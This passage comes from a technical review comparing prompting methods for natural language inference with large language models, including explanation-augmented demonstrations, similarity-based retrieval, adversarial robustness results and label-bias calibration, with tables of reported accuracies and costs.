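Honda and Oka read GPT-4o's outputs on ANLI's first round to see what X²-ICL did differently from X-ICL. The two methods led to different answers on 42 items. On 24 of these, the answer was neutral with X-ICL and entailment or contradiction with X²-ICL, and on 14 the reverse was true. X-ICL often led the model to answer neutral because the premise didn't state something outright. For example, one premise describes an equation named after the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, and the hypothesis is that he was very influential. With X-ICL,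 GPT-4o answered neutral because the premise didn't establish how influential he was. With X²-ICL, it took the equation's name as sufficient evidence and correctly chose entailment.

The method can also stop a model from inferring more than the premise supports. In another item, the premise is that an album received good reviews and had a particular producer, and the hypothesis is that the band got those reviews because of him. With X-ICL, the model predicted entailment. With X²-ICL, its explanation was that the premise doesn't link the reviews to the producer, and it correctly predicted neutral.

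In 7 of 100 test items, X-ICL was right and X²-ICL was wrong. Three of these errors involved outside knowledge, two involved a doubtful inference from the premise, and two relied on missing information. In one of the outside-knowledge errors, the premise mentions a 1962 film by Rudolph Maté, and the hypothesis is that he began directing in 1960. GPT-4o cited his long film career before 1960 and chose contradiction, but the official label is neutral. Honda and Oka consider such knowledge inappropriate for NLI. However, many ANLI items require outside facts, so a model can't just learn to ignore outside knowledge.

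Writing three explanations doesn't help if the model argues poorly for the correct label, and this caused other errors. In one example, the premise is that a racing driver currently competes in a series, and the hypothesis is that he "used to compete" in it. The official label is contradiction. GPT-4o explained that label by writing that the premise doesn't contradict the hypothesis, and it chose entailment.

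### Expense and other limits

For GPT-4o on SNLI, with prices from May 2025, the average cost per item was:

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain demonstrations | 366 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.0009 |
| X-ICL | 539 | 37 | 0.79 | 0.0017 |
| X²-ICL | 1,240 | 120 | 1.83 | 0.0043 |

At these rates, labelling SNLI's 10,000 test pairs would cost about $9 with plain demonstrations and $43 with X²-ICL. ANLI would cost more per item because its premises are longer.

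The method also needs a short, fixed list of labels. A task with 50 categories would require 400 explanations for eight demonstrations, and another 50 for every test item. The method can't be applied directly to open-ended questions, which have no list of possible answers.

Honda and Oka add that X²-ICL depends on strong reasoning ability and report larger improvements for more capable models. Their NLI results support this only weakly. Gemini-1.5-Pro and the much smaller Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-8B each gained about 1.4 points over X-ICL on the challenge sets. The small models also had help from GPT-4o, which wrote the explanations in their demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1-8B's loss on PAWS supports the claim more strongly.

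As of December 2026, there seem to be no independent replications of X²-ICL and no results for newer models. All the evidence therefore comes from one study of five models from 2024 and early 2025. Four of those models weren't trained to reason before answering, so it is unclear how much the method would help models that already compare several possible answers on their own.

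## Choosing demonstrations by similarity, number and length

X-ICL and X²-ICL add explanations to a random set of demonstrations. Retrieval-based selection picks different demonstrations for each test item and adds nothing to them, on the theory that a model learns more from pairs that resemble the one it has to label. This requires a large pool of labelled pairs and a way to score how closely each one resembles the test item.

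### Three retrieval methods

One method compares sentence embeddings. An encoder compresses each premise-hypothesis pair into a single vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each candidate demonstration is scored by the cosine similarity between its vector and the test pair's, and the eight candidates with the highest scores go into the prompt.

BM25, a formula from search engines, matches words instead. In simplified form, the score of a candidate $z$ for a test item $x$ is

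$$\text{score}(x, z) = \sum_{s \in x} \text{idf}(s)\,\text{tf}(s, z)$$

where $\text{tf}$ reflects how often the word $s$ appears in the candidate and $\text{idf}$ is larger for rare words. A shared "accordion" therefore counts for much more than a shared "man".

Both methods score candidates one at a time, so they may pick eight near-copies of the same pair. Set-BSR, which Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, introduced, scores the demonstrations as a group. It gives every token its own embedding, which depends on the surrounding words. For each token $x_i$ of the test item, it finds the closest token $z_j$ in any demonstration in the set $Z$, and then averages these best matches:

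$$\text{Set-BSR}(x, Z) = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_i \max_{z \in Z} \max_j\; \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_j$$

Suppose three words of a test item matter, and three candidates match them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | "never" | "twelve" | "bridge" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Ranking the candidates individually selects A and B, but their best matches total 1.8, the same as A's alone. A and C together reach 2.6. Trying every group of eight would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly adds whichever candidate raises coverage the most. If no candidate raises it, the algorithm starts covering the item again from scratch. The most similar demonstration goes last in the prompt, next to the test item.

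Set-BSR worked best on tasks that combine several operations, such as turning requests into code. For a request to set up a meeting with Jim and his manager, selecting demonstrations by cosine similarity returned near-paraphrases about meeting Jim, none of which showed how to look up a manager. Set-BSR included a less similar request about Doug and his boss, which showed this step.

The same paper reports a large gain from Set-BSR on MultiNLI. With GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2021, random demonstrations gave 41.9% accuracy, BM25 42.2%, cosine similarity 44.0% and Set-BSR 78.6%. Better examples are unlikely to be the whole reason, because the encoder behind Set-BSR was a DeBERTa model already fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Its embeddings probably reflect the label it would predict, so the retrieved pairs would tend to share the test item's label, and GPT-Neo could do well by copying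 that label. Gupta, Gardner and Singh report that token matching also beats cosine similarity when both use the same encoder, but that comparison doesn't show how much the encoder's NLI training contributes.

### Why similar pairs can mislead

Challenge sets contain many pairs whose wording suggests the wrong label. For example, the invented premise "Three bald men sit bareheaded on a bench" entails the hypothesis "Nobody is wearing a hat". A retriever that matches "nobody" will fetch contradictions, since nearly all SNLI hypotheses with that word are labeled as contradictions.

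HANS poses the same problem with word overlap. Half of its items are non-entailments, but McCoy and colleagues found that about 89% of the MultiNLI training pairs with complete overlap are entailments. If a retriever picked eight of these pairs at random for a HANS item, seven would be entailments on average, and in about 40% of prompts, all eight would be entailments.

Every demonstration in these prompts would be correctly labelled. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, give a similar example from sentiment analysis. The demonstration "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled negative, may push a model towards the wrong answer for "I can say this is a beautiful place". In their experiment, they replaced between a quarter and all of a prompt's 32 film-review demonstrations with correctly labelled edited versions. Accuracy fell in every model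 family, in some cases below the zero-shot score. They didn't test NLI or use a retriever, so their results support the mechanism but don't measure its effect on challenge sets.

Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar reasoning. As Honda and Oka point out, two pairs on unrelated topics can both be neutral because each hypothesis adds something its premise doesn't mention. None of the three methods directly selects demonstrations for similar reasoning.

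### Retrieval on SNLI and the challenge sets

He and colleagues compared the three methods with plain random demonstrations and with X-ICL. The challenge-set columns are averages over the seven NLI challenge sets, with each ANLI round counted separately.

| Method | GPT-3.5-turbo, SNLI | GPT-3.5-turbo, challenge sets | GPT-3.5-turbo, gap | Zephyr 7B, SNLI | Zephyr 7B, challenge sets | Zephyr 7B, gap |
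|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 71.9 | 61.4 | 10.5 | 67.1 | 57.2 | 9.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 75.0 | 58.1 | 16.9 | 77.0 | 55.6 | 21.4 |
| BM25 | 71.4 | 56.0 | 15.4 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 16.4 |
| Set-BSR | 77.4 | 59.5 | 17.9 | 79.9 | 59.7 | 20.2 |
| X-ICL | 75.5 | 69.8 | 5.6 | 74.2 | 63.7 | 10.5 |

Choosing demonstrations by cosine similarity or BM25 lowered challenge-set accuracy for both models. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Set-BSR lowered challenge-set accuracy by 1.9 points but raised SNLI accuracy by 5.5 points.

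For Zephyr, Set-BSR raised accuracy over random demonstrations by 12.8 points on SNLI but only 2.5 points on the challenge sets, which doubled the gap between the two. Judging by the gap alone would favour both random demonstrations and BM25 over Set-BSR for this model, although BM25 scored about 10 points lower than Set-BSR on SNLI and 6 points lower on the challenge sets.

He and colleagues suggest that retrieval methods overfit to in-distribution tests. That describes GPT-3.5-turbo reasonably well, but Set-BSR still helped Zephyr on the challenge sets as a whole, though much less than on in-distribution tests.

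X-ICL had the best challenge-set accuracy for both models, but Set-BSR had the best SNLI accuracy. By the threshold used earlier for X²-ICL, X-ICL is the better choice if more than about 16% of the items resemble the challenge sets for GPT-3.5-turbo, or more than 59% for Zephyr. The two methods differ both in how demonstrations were chosen and in whether they had explanations, because writing explanations for the whole training set, as Set-BSR would have needed, was too expensive. The study therefore doesn't show how well the two methods would work together.

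### Set-BSR with GPT-4o and Phi-4

Averages can hide large differences between test sets, and Honda and Oka report results for each set separately. The table gives accuracy with Set-BSR and, in brackets, the change from plain demonstrations in percentage points.

| Test set | GPT-4o | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.6 (−0.4) | 87.7 (+2.2) |
| HANS | 85.4 (−2.7) | 83.4 (+2.4) |
| NaN | 77.6 (+1.7) | 76.9 (+2.7) |
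| PISP | 80.0 (+2.1) | 71.5 (−0.1) |
| Stress tests | 78.0 (−0.3) | 76.3 (+2.0) |
| ANLI R1 | 74.4 (+3.8) | 76.5 (+6.3) |
| ANLI R2 | 58.7 (−2.4) | 56.4 (−3.9) |
| ANLI R3 | 61.2 (−0.4) | 58.4 (−2.8) |

Averaged over the seven challenge columns, Set-BSR raised GPT-4o's score by 0.3 points and Phi-4's by 0.9, while X²-ICL raised them by 4.7 and 4.3. Misleading similarity should lower scores most on HANS and PISP, but only GPT-4o's HANS score fell noticeably, and Phi-4's rose. Either misleading demonstrations affect these models less than they affected older ones, or Set-BSR's token matching avoids selecting the most misleading ones.

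Set-BSR beat X²-ICL on an NLI challenge set only once, when Phi-4 scored 76.54% with Set-BSR and 75.38% with X²-ICL on ANLI's first round. If that test set has 260 pairs, as the published scores imply, the difference is three pairs. Set-BSR's gain over plain demonstrations was larger, at 6.3 points, or about 16 pairs.

Both models gained on the first round and lost on the second and third. All of the ANLI demonstrations came from first-round training data, so the retriever could find close matches only for first-round items. For the later rounds, whose writers were trying to fool stronger models, the nearest first-round pairs seem to have been worse demonstrations than random ones. Set-BSR's encoder may have contributed too. If Honda and Oka kept the default, it was a model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, and ANLI's writers were trying to fool encoders trained in much the same way. If the encoder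 gets a pair wrong, the retriever could fill the prompt with examples of the wrong label. The labels of the retrieved demonstrations would show whether this happened, but neither study reports them.

The methods also need very different amounts of labelled data. Set-BSR searched up to 44,000 labelled pairs, while X-ICL and X²-ICL used eight demonstrations and three further pairs with human explanations. Honda and Oka therefore recommend retrieval for tasks with plenty of labelled data and explanations for tasks with little. Even with its much larger pool, Set-BSR had lower accuracy than X²-ICL on nearly all of the NLI challenge sets. On the paraphrase set PAWS, it beat X²-ICL for GPT-4o, 72.3% to 70.9%.

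### Perturbed test items and demonstrations

Retrieval could help when an adversary has altered a familiar item, since the original's neighbours may still be the right ones to show. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, tested this with Llama 2 7B and eight demonstrations on six datasets, including RTE and MultiNLI. Three of their attacks change the test item, through typing errors or substitute words, until the model gets it wrong. Three others leave the test item alone and change the demonstrations, one by altering words and two by swapping labels. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

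$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

For example, typing errors and similar small changes cut MultiNLI accuracy with random demonstrations from 53.6% to 16.9%, an attack success rate of 68.5%. In the table below, each of the last two columns averages the three attacks of one type. SBERT and Instructor are sentence-embedding retrievers.

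| Dataset | Demonstrations | Accuracy before | Success rate, test item changed | Success rate, demonstrations changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Random | 73.0 | 85.3 | 54.7 |
| | BM25 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 57.3 |
| | SBERT | 72.2 | 88.2 | 62.5 |
| | Instructor | 73.3 | 82.5 | 61.6 |
| MultiNLI | Random | 53.6 | 55.8 | 55.0 |
| | BM25 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 66.1 |
| | SBERT | 57.8 | 55.8 | 66.6 |
| | Instructor | 54.3 | 51.5 | 69.2 |

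Yu and colleagues found that retrieval with Instructor lowered the success of attacks on test items by 4.9 points over all six datasets. On the two inference datasets, the benefit depended on the retriever. BM25 helped considerably on RTE but not on MultiNLI, Instructor helped a little on both, and SBERT helped on neither.

Attacks that changed the demonstrations succeeded more often when a retriever had chosen them, especially on MultiNLI, where the success rate was 11 to 14 points higher. The average increase across all the datasets was much smaller. Yu and colleagues think that models rely too heavily on demonstrations that closely resemble the test item. Label swapping is a worst case, because the attack looks for the swaps that hurt each item most, but it suggests that retrieval needs a pool with reliable labels. ANLI's training data is not ideal for this because it contains unchecked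 pairs.

They also tried a defence that needs no training. It adds 16,206 attacked training examples to the pool so that an attacked test item can retrieve similar attacked examples. On RTE, this cut the success rate of attacks on test items from 88.2% to 58.5% with SBERT and from 74.1% to 63.0% with BM25. The added examples came from the same three attacks as the test, so the defence may work less well against a new attack. How they built the pool is not entirely clear, because they mention 7,293 distinct training examples but list only 2,489 for RTE.

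These attacks make small edits to ordinary items. ANLI's writers composed new hypotheses, for which there is no unaltered original with helpful neighbours.

### The number and label of demonstrations

Two other studies examine simpler questions about selection without using a retriever. Dikaios and colleagues gave five small instruction-tuned models between 0 and 15 demonstrations from MultiNLI and two other inference datasets, QNLI and SciTail. They repeated each test with ten random sets of demonstrations and scored the labels by likelihood. The table gives macro-F1 on MultiNLI.

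| Model | No demonstrations | Best result | Demonstrations in best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5 | 45.4 | 1 (entailment) |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.8 | 80.6 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.7 | 71.8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 68.6 | 1 (entailment) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.9 | 80.9 | 15 |

The best number of demonstrations varies by model, even on one dataset. Accuracy levelled off at around ten in Madaan and colleagues' tests of base models, but here Llama 3.1 did best with one, and Gemma 2 gained only a point from fifteen. Phi-4-mini had the oddest results. It gave almost every pair the same label with one demonstration and did badly with up to five, but with fifteen it matched a model more than twice its size. The gains are slightly inflated because the best number was chosen on the same items used for scoring.

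When the prompt had only one demonstration, its label often mattered. An entailment example worked best for Gemma 2 and both Llama models on MultiNLI, while Mistral showed no significant preference. Dikaios and colleagues suspect that entailment examples carry more useful information. Their own data suggest another possibility, that the example mainly shifts the model's preference among labels. They compared the proportions of predicted labels, $\hat{p}_y$, with the true ones, $p_y$:

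$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |\hat{p}_y - p_y|$$

For Llama 3.1, this distance was 0.14 without demonstrations, 0.01 after an entailment example and 0.30 after a neutral one. In the last case, at least 30% of its answers would have to change for the proportions to be correct. The entailment example happened to cancel the model's existing bias. Gemma 2 had almost no such bias without demonstrations (0.01), and adding any one example made its proportions less accurate.

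All these demonstrations came from the same dataset as the test items, so the study doesn't show which number or label is best under distribution shift.

### Short and long demonstrations

A longer prompt takes more compute, so it matters whether the prompt is filled with many short demonstrations or a few long ones. Perez and colleagues studied this mainly on question answering, where short demonstrations usually worked better, then tested it on ANLI's third round. They sorted candidate demonstrations into four length ranges and limited the whole prompt to 4,000 tokens, including the instruction and the test item. Each prompt used random demonstrations from a single range. The table gives the best macro-F1 for each range, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

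| Model | 45–63 tokens | 100–118 tokens | 155–173 tokens | 210–411 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.9 (48) | 66.8 (24) | 64.2 (6) | 66.1 (14) |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 (6) | 62.6 (28) | 62.3 (1) | 63.3 (17) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 50.8 (67) | 53.2 (28) | 49.6 (24) | 52.2 (18) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.9 (55) | 51.4 (24) | 48.8 (5) | 50.0 (13) |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.4 (6) | 49.0 (29) | 49.2 (8) | 50.4 (1) |

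Qwen 3 30B, the sixth model, also did best in the second range, with 64.1. Five of the six models therefore did best in one of the two shorter ranges. This is weak evidence for short demonstrations, because five or more models would do so about 11% of the time even if length made no difference. For Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B, the longest demonstrations came within a point of the best.

The second range worked best for three models. It is also close to the typical length of a third-round pair, so those models may have benefited because the demonstrations resembled the test items, rather than because they were short. This would fit with short SNLI captions harming GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on ANLI's long passages.

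Using more demonstrations didn't reliably improve results either. Phi-4 did best with six short ones, which used only a fraction of the budget. Phi-4-mini did best with one, although a single demonstration had ruined its MultiNLI results in the other study. The two studies used different prompts and different methods of reading the label, so a model's best number of demonstrations on one dataset may not be best in another set-up. Perez and colleagues didn't select demonstrations by relevance, and it is untested whether length still matters when a retriever selects similar pairs.

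## Changing instructions, correcting label bias or dropping demonstrations

If demonstrations from the wrong dataset mislead a model, an experimenter can leave them out. *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* (Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar, 2025) tested this with six families of open models on several classification tasks. When the test items were adversarial or differed from the demonstrations in domain or dialect, accuracy was significantly lower than in-distribution, and it fell further as the number of demonstrations rose. Zero-shot prompts that described the target data closed the gap to few-shot prompting with in-domain demonstrations. For ANLI, such a prompt might describe the premise as a passage of several sentences and note that the hypothesis may reuse its words in a misleading way.

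This workshop paper has the most direct test of shifted demonstrations, but its abstract combines all the tasks and gives no scores or dataset names, so the NLI results can't be separated out. The abstract also describes accuracy as "inversely proportional" to the number of demonstrations, which probably means only that accuracy fell as demonstrations were added, not that doubling them halved it.

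Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would remove only the part of the accuracy gap caused by mismatched demonstrations, which was about half for GPT-3.5-turbo with SNLI demonstrations on ANLI's first round. Mismatched demonstrations can also be better than none. In the BOSS results, ANLI scores with MultiNLI demonstrations were 2 to 3 points higher than zero-shot scores, although a good description of ANLI might have helped as much. Dropping demonstrations is riskier for base models, which did poorly on NLI without them.

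### The wording of the question

Without demonstrations, a prompt is little more than an instruction and a test item, so its wording matters a great deal. Wording turns out to matter even when there are demonstrations. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber and colleagues tested 1,536 combinations of model and prompt settings on the same 600 ANLI items. Every demonstration and every test item had an instruction around it, and the two could be worded differently. For each setting $\lambda$, such as the number of demonstrations, they fitted a line across all combinations of the others:

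$$\text{Acc} = \beta_1 \lambda + \beta_0$$

Here $\beta_1$ is roughly the average change in accuracy from changing that one setting. For example, if prompts with two demonstrations averaged 44% and prompts with five averaged 46%, the effect would be 2 points.

The wording around the test item had by far the largest effect. The number of demonstrations, the mix of their labels and the wording around them had small but reliable effects. However, the comparison of wordings was partly between ones already known to perform well and ones known to perform badly, which makes a large effect more likely.

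Since the same paper also found little difference between MultiNLI demonstrations and adversarial ones, it makes sense to try several wordings before collecting better demonstrations. But the best wording in one setup may not be the best in another, because the effect of wording depended on the other settings more than the effect of any other factor did. Choosing a wording also takes many labelled items from the target dataset. With 100 items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so only large differences between wordings would be detectable.

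### How calibration works

A prompt can make a model favour one label whatever the test item is. Calibration leaves the prompt alone and corrects the probabilities that come out. The simplest version is contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021:

1. The experimenter puts the usual demonstrations in the prompt, followed by an input with no content, such as "N/A" for both the premise and the hypothesis.
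2. The model's label probabilities for this input serve as an estimate of its bias.
3. The experimenter runs the real test item with the same demonstrations.
4. The experimenter divides each label's probability by the estimate from step 2 and picks the label with the largest result.

With $x_0$ for the empty input, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, D)}{p_\theta(y \mid x_0, D)}$$

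In this invented example, calibration changes the answer from entailment to neutral:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Test item | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Test item divided by empty input | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.83 |

Entailment is still the most likely label for the test item, but it is slightly less likely than it was for an empty input, and neutral is 50% more likely.

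Calibration applies the same correction to every test item, so it can fix a general bias toward entailment. But it can't separate items where the word "nobody" is misleading from items where it is informative, or supply a fact that the model lacks.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that an empty input is also a poor choice for NLI. If the premise and the hypothesis are both "N/A", they are identical, so a model may reasonably predict that one entails the other. The estimate then includes a real judgement as well as the bias. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of Google's 2023 model PaLM 2, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

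However, this explanation doesn't quite fit the result, so the cause of the failure is not fully clear. Dividing by an inflated estimate for entailment should make the model choose entailment too rarely, but Zhou and colleagues report that the calibrated predictions leaned towards it.

### Estimating the bias from the test data

In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) replaced "N/A" with random words from the test data. They argue that a model's bias has three sources: the label words, the demonstrations, and the typical vocabulary of the task. The effect of vocabulary is easiest to see in hate speech detection. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words, but assigned 95% to "hate" when given random words from a collection of tweets. An empty input such as "N/A"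 can't reveal this bias because it contains none of the task's vocabulary.

Their method, domain-context calibration, pools the words of the unlabelled test items and draws words at random from the pool to make texts of the items' average length. It averages the label probabilities over 20 such texts and divides by that average, as before. About 50 unlabelled items supply enough words. The table gives macro-F1 with eight demonstrations on four small inference datasets. Fei and colleagues didn't test GPT-3 on the last two.

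| Dataset (labels) | GPT-J, uncalibrated | GPT-J, contextual | GPT-J, domain-context | GPT-3, uncalibrated | GPT-3, contextual | GPT-3, domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (2) | 43.1 | 37.8 | 50.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| CB (3) | 24.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 | 53.7 | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| SICK (3) | 25.6 | 41.1 | 41.4 | – | – | – |
| WNLI (2) | 33.5 | 33.9 | 38.1 | – | – | – |

Domain-context calibration raised all four of GPT-J's scores, but its RTE score only reached about chance. Much of the gain probably came from GPT-J no longer giving nearly every pair the same label. GPT-3 gained 2.7 points on RTE and lost 2.6 on CB, but its scores varied too much between sets of demonstrations for these changes to show a clear effect.

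This method can help less on NLI than on other tasks, since Fei and colleagues found the least vocabulary bias in NLI. They suggest that adversarial items could increase this bias, but they didn't test any NLI challenge sets.

Random words don't form a premise and a hypothesis, so they may also give a poor estimate for NLI. Zhou and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their batch calibration averages the label probabilities over $M$ real, unlabelled test items:

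$$\bar{p}(y \mid D) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_\theta(y \mid x_i, D)$$

*Batch Calibration* describes the correction as dividing by this average, or subtracting on a logarithmic scale. It needs no extra model calls because the experimenter has to run the test items anyway. Around ten items give a good estimate. The paper reports results for MultiNLI and all three ANLI rounds, averaged over five choices of demonstrations. The prompts were "1-shot", which seems to mean one demonstration per label. The table shows accuracy in percent.

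| Model | Test set | Uncalibrated | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | MultiNLI | 68.5 | 60.1 | 63.5 | 75.1 |
| | ANLI R1 | 46.2 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 59.8 |
| | ANLI R2 | 40.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 50.2 |
| | ANLI R3 | 42.5 | 38.8 | 43.7 | 55.8 |
| PaLM 2-L | MultiNLI | 72.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 81.3 |
| | ANLI R1 | 63.1 | 71.9 | 73.6 | 75.0 |
| | ANLI R2 | 58.4 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 67.3 |
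| | ANLI R3 | 61.4 | 67.3 | 66.2 | 66.4 |

Batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average on ANLI by 12.2 points and PaLM 2-L's by 8.6. Both gains are larger than any X²-ICL achieved on ANLI, and accuracy on the ordinary dataset rose instead of falling. The comparison favors calibration, though, because the PaLM 2 models are older and their prompts probably had only three demonstrations, so there may have been more label bias to remove. Nobody seems to have published batch calibration results for GPT-4o or the other models Honda and Oka tested.

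On ANLI, the choice of calibration method made little difference for PaLM 2-L. Even calibrating with "N/A" inputs raised its average by 7.3 points. For PaLM 2-S, the two older methods lowered the average by 2 to 3 points.

The accuracy gap between MultiNLI and ANLI would not reflect most of these effects. PaLM 2-L gained 8.6 points on both datasets, so its gap stayed at 11.8 points.

Batch calibration works best if the labels are balanced, as they are in ANLI's test sets. Suppose that 80% of a system's real inputs are entailments and the model handles them well, with average probabilities of 0.8 for entailment, 0.1 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction. Batch calibration would treat the high average for entailment as bias and divide each probability by its label's average. A pair with probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 would then score 0.94, 1.50 and 1.00, changing the answer from entailment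 to neutral. Outside NLI, the method lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on the paraphrase dataset QQP from 82.6% to 79.6%.

With some labelled data, the experimenter can adjust the strength of the correction. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on PaLM 2-S, this raised average accuracy over 13 tasks by 1 point, but it made no difference on MultiNLI and lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points on each ANLI round.

None of these calibration studies includes HANS, which would be an interesting test because every pair in it has complete word overlap. If overlap raises the probability of entailment by a similar amount for every pair, batch calibration would remove the increase as though it were ordinary label bias. Accuracy on HANS could then rise even though the model still relied on overlap, and the improvement might disappear on a set of pairs with varying overlap.

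### Bias from the content of the demonstrations

Demonstrations can bias a model towards a label even when their labels are balanced. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J four sets of news articles as demonstrations, each with the same labels in the same order. The articles in one set all related to business, whatever their label, and the other three sets leaned towards sports, world news and technology respectively. The test items were evenly split among the four topics, so an unbiased model would give each label an average probability of about 25%. "Business" averaged about 34% with the business-leaning set and 25% to 28% with the others. "Technology" averaged about 28% with the technology-leaning set and 18% to 21% with the others.

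Jang and colleagues call this a demonstration shortcut. The model responds to what the demonstrations' texts already suggest to it, and not to how the prompt pairs texts with labels. Their correction, In-Context Calibration, estimates the bias from the demonstrations themselves:

1. The experimenter takes one demonstration out of the prompt and has the model label it, using the remaining ones as demonstrations. This gives the probabilities $P_i$.
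2. The experimenter repeats this with the words of the removed text shuffled, which gives $P_{R(i)}$.
3. After doing the same for all $K$ demonstrations, the experimenter averages the results and divides the test item's probabilities by the average.

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, D)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\lambda P_i(y) + (1-\lambda) P_{R(i)}(y)\right)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between intact and shuffled texts. With eight demonstrations, the method needs 16 extra model calls but no data from the test set. The table gives average macro-F1 on five inference datasets (ANLI, RTE, CB, SICK and WNLI).

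| Method | OPT 6.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 34.2 | 47.8 |
| Contextual | 32.6 | 51.5 |
| Domain-context | 31.6 | 49.6 |
| In-Context, shuffled texts only ($\lambda = 0$) | 33.8 | 45.4 |
| In-Context, equal weights ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 39.8 | 55.1 |
| In-Context, intact texts only ($\lambda = 1$) | 44.5 | 54.7 |

Using shuffled texts alone lowered both models' scores. This makes sense for NLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate and shuffling destroys that relation. For sentiment, where single words carry much of the meaning, including the shuffled texts helped GPT-J.

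The results on ANLI alone are much less encouraging. In-Context Calibration raised OPT's macro-F1 from 22.4 to 29.4 at 2.7 billion parameters, from 21.5 to 31.6 at 6.7 billion, and from 21.6 to 30.7 at 13 billion. Random guessing among three balanced labels would score about 33, and always giving the same label about 17. The method seems to have spread the answers more evenly across the labels without making these models any good at ANLI.

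Jang and colleagues took the demonstrations and test items from the same dataset. Their experiment shows that the content of demonstrations can bias a model, but not how well the correction works when the demonstrations and test items come from different sources.

### Other ways to change the prompt

Another approach is to remove misleading patterns from the demonstrations instead of correcting for them afterwards. Sun and colleagues (2024) used demonstrations with random labels and added a minimal task description. Random labels are unlikely to support a false rule such as "negation means contradiction", but the description then has to explain what the labels mean. The method relies on Min and colleagues' finding that random labels often do little harm. Random labels are riskier with larger models, which learn more from the labels.

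Random labels also remove any useful information the correct labels would give the model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed batch calibration, instead balanced the labels for each concept in the demonstrations. For example, if all the pairs about sport are contradictions, the experimenter would add pairs about sport with other labels. This works only for patterns the experimenter knows about. Si and colleagues also found that counterexamples in the prompt weaken a shortcut but don't eliminate it.

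A program can also search for a better instruction automatically. Li and colleagues (2023) used unlabelled data from the target source to guide the search. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, instead prepares for a range of possible shifts. An ordinary search looks for the instruction $q$ with the best average result on an evaluation distribution $P$. This one looks for the instruction whose worst result is best, over all distributions $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of $P$:

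$$\max_q\; \min_{Q:\, D_f(Q \,\|\, P) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[u(q, x)\right]$$

Here $u$ is the score on one item and $D_f$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose instruction A gets 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones right, while B gets 84% and 62%. If 20% of the items are hard, A leads by 82.0% to 79.6%. If the share of hard items can rise as high as 50%, A's worst-case accuracy is 70% and B's is 73%, so the robust search selects B.

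Li reports a gain of about 25 points under domain shift on an automatic debugging task, with accuracy still above 96% on stable tasks such as identifying cause and effect. Neither is an NLI task. The method also protects only against shifts within the chosen distance, and that distance is hard to choose for a challenge set that doesn't exist yet.

### What each method requires

The calibration methods need label probabilities, which some commercial models don't expose. The extra model calls listed for them in the table are for one set of demonstrations. Retrieval-based selection gives every test item its own demonstrations, so contextual, domain-context and In-Context Calibration would need those calls for every item.

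| Method | Output probabilities | Data from the target source | Known shortcut | Extra tokens or model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt that describes the target data | No | Enough knowledge to describe it | No | Usually fewer tokens |
| Choosing among several wordings | No | Labelled items | No | One run over those items per wording |
| Contextual calibration | Yes | None | No | 1 call |
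| Domain-context calibration | Yes | About 50 unlabelled items | No | 20 calls |
| Batch calibration | Yes | About 10 unlabelled items | No | None |
| In-Context Calibration | Yes | None | No | 16 calls for eight demonstrations |
| Random labels with a task description | No | None | No | A short description |
| Balancing concepts | No | None | Yes | Possibly more demonstrations |
| Prompt search with target data | No | Unlabelled items | No | Many calls during the search |
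| DRO-InstructZero | No | None, but an assumed size of shift | No | Many calls during the search |
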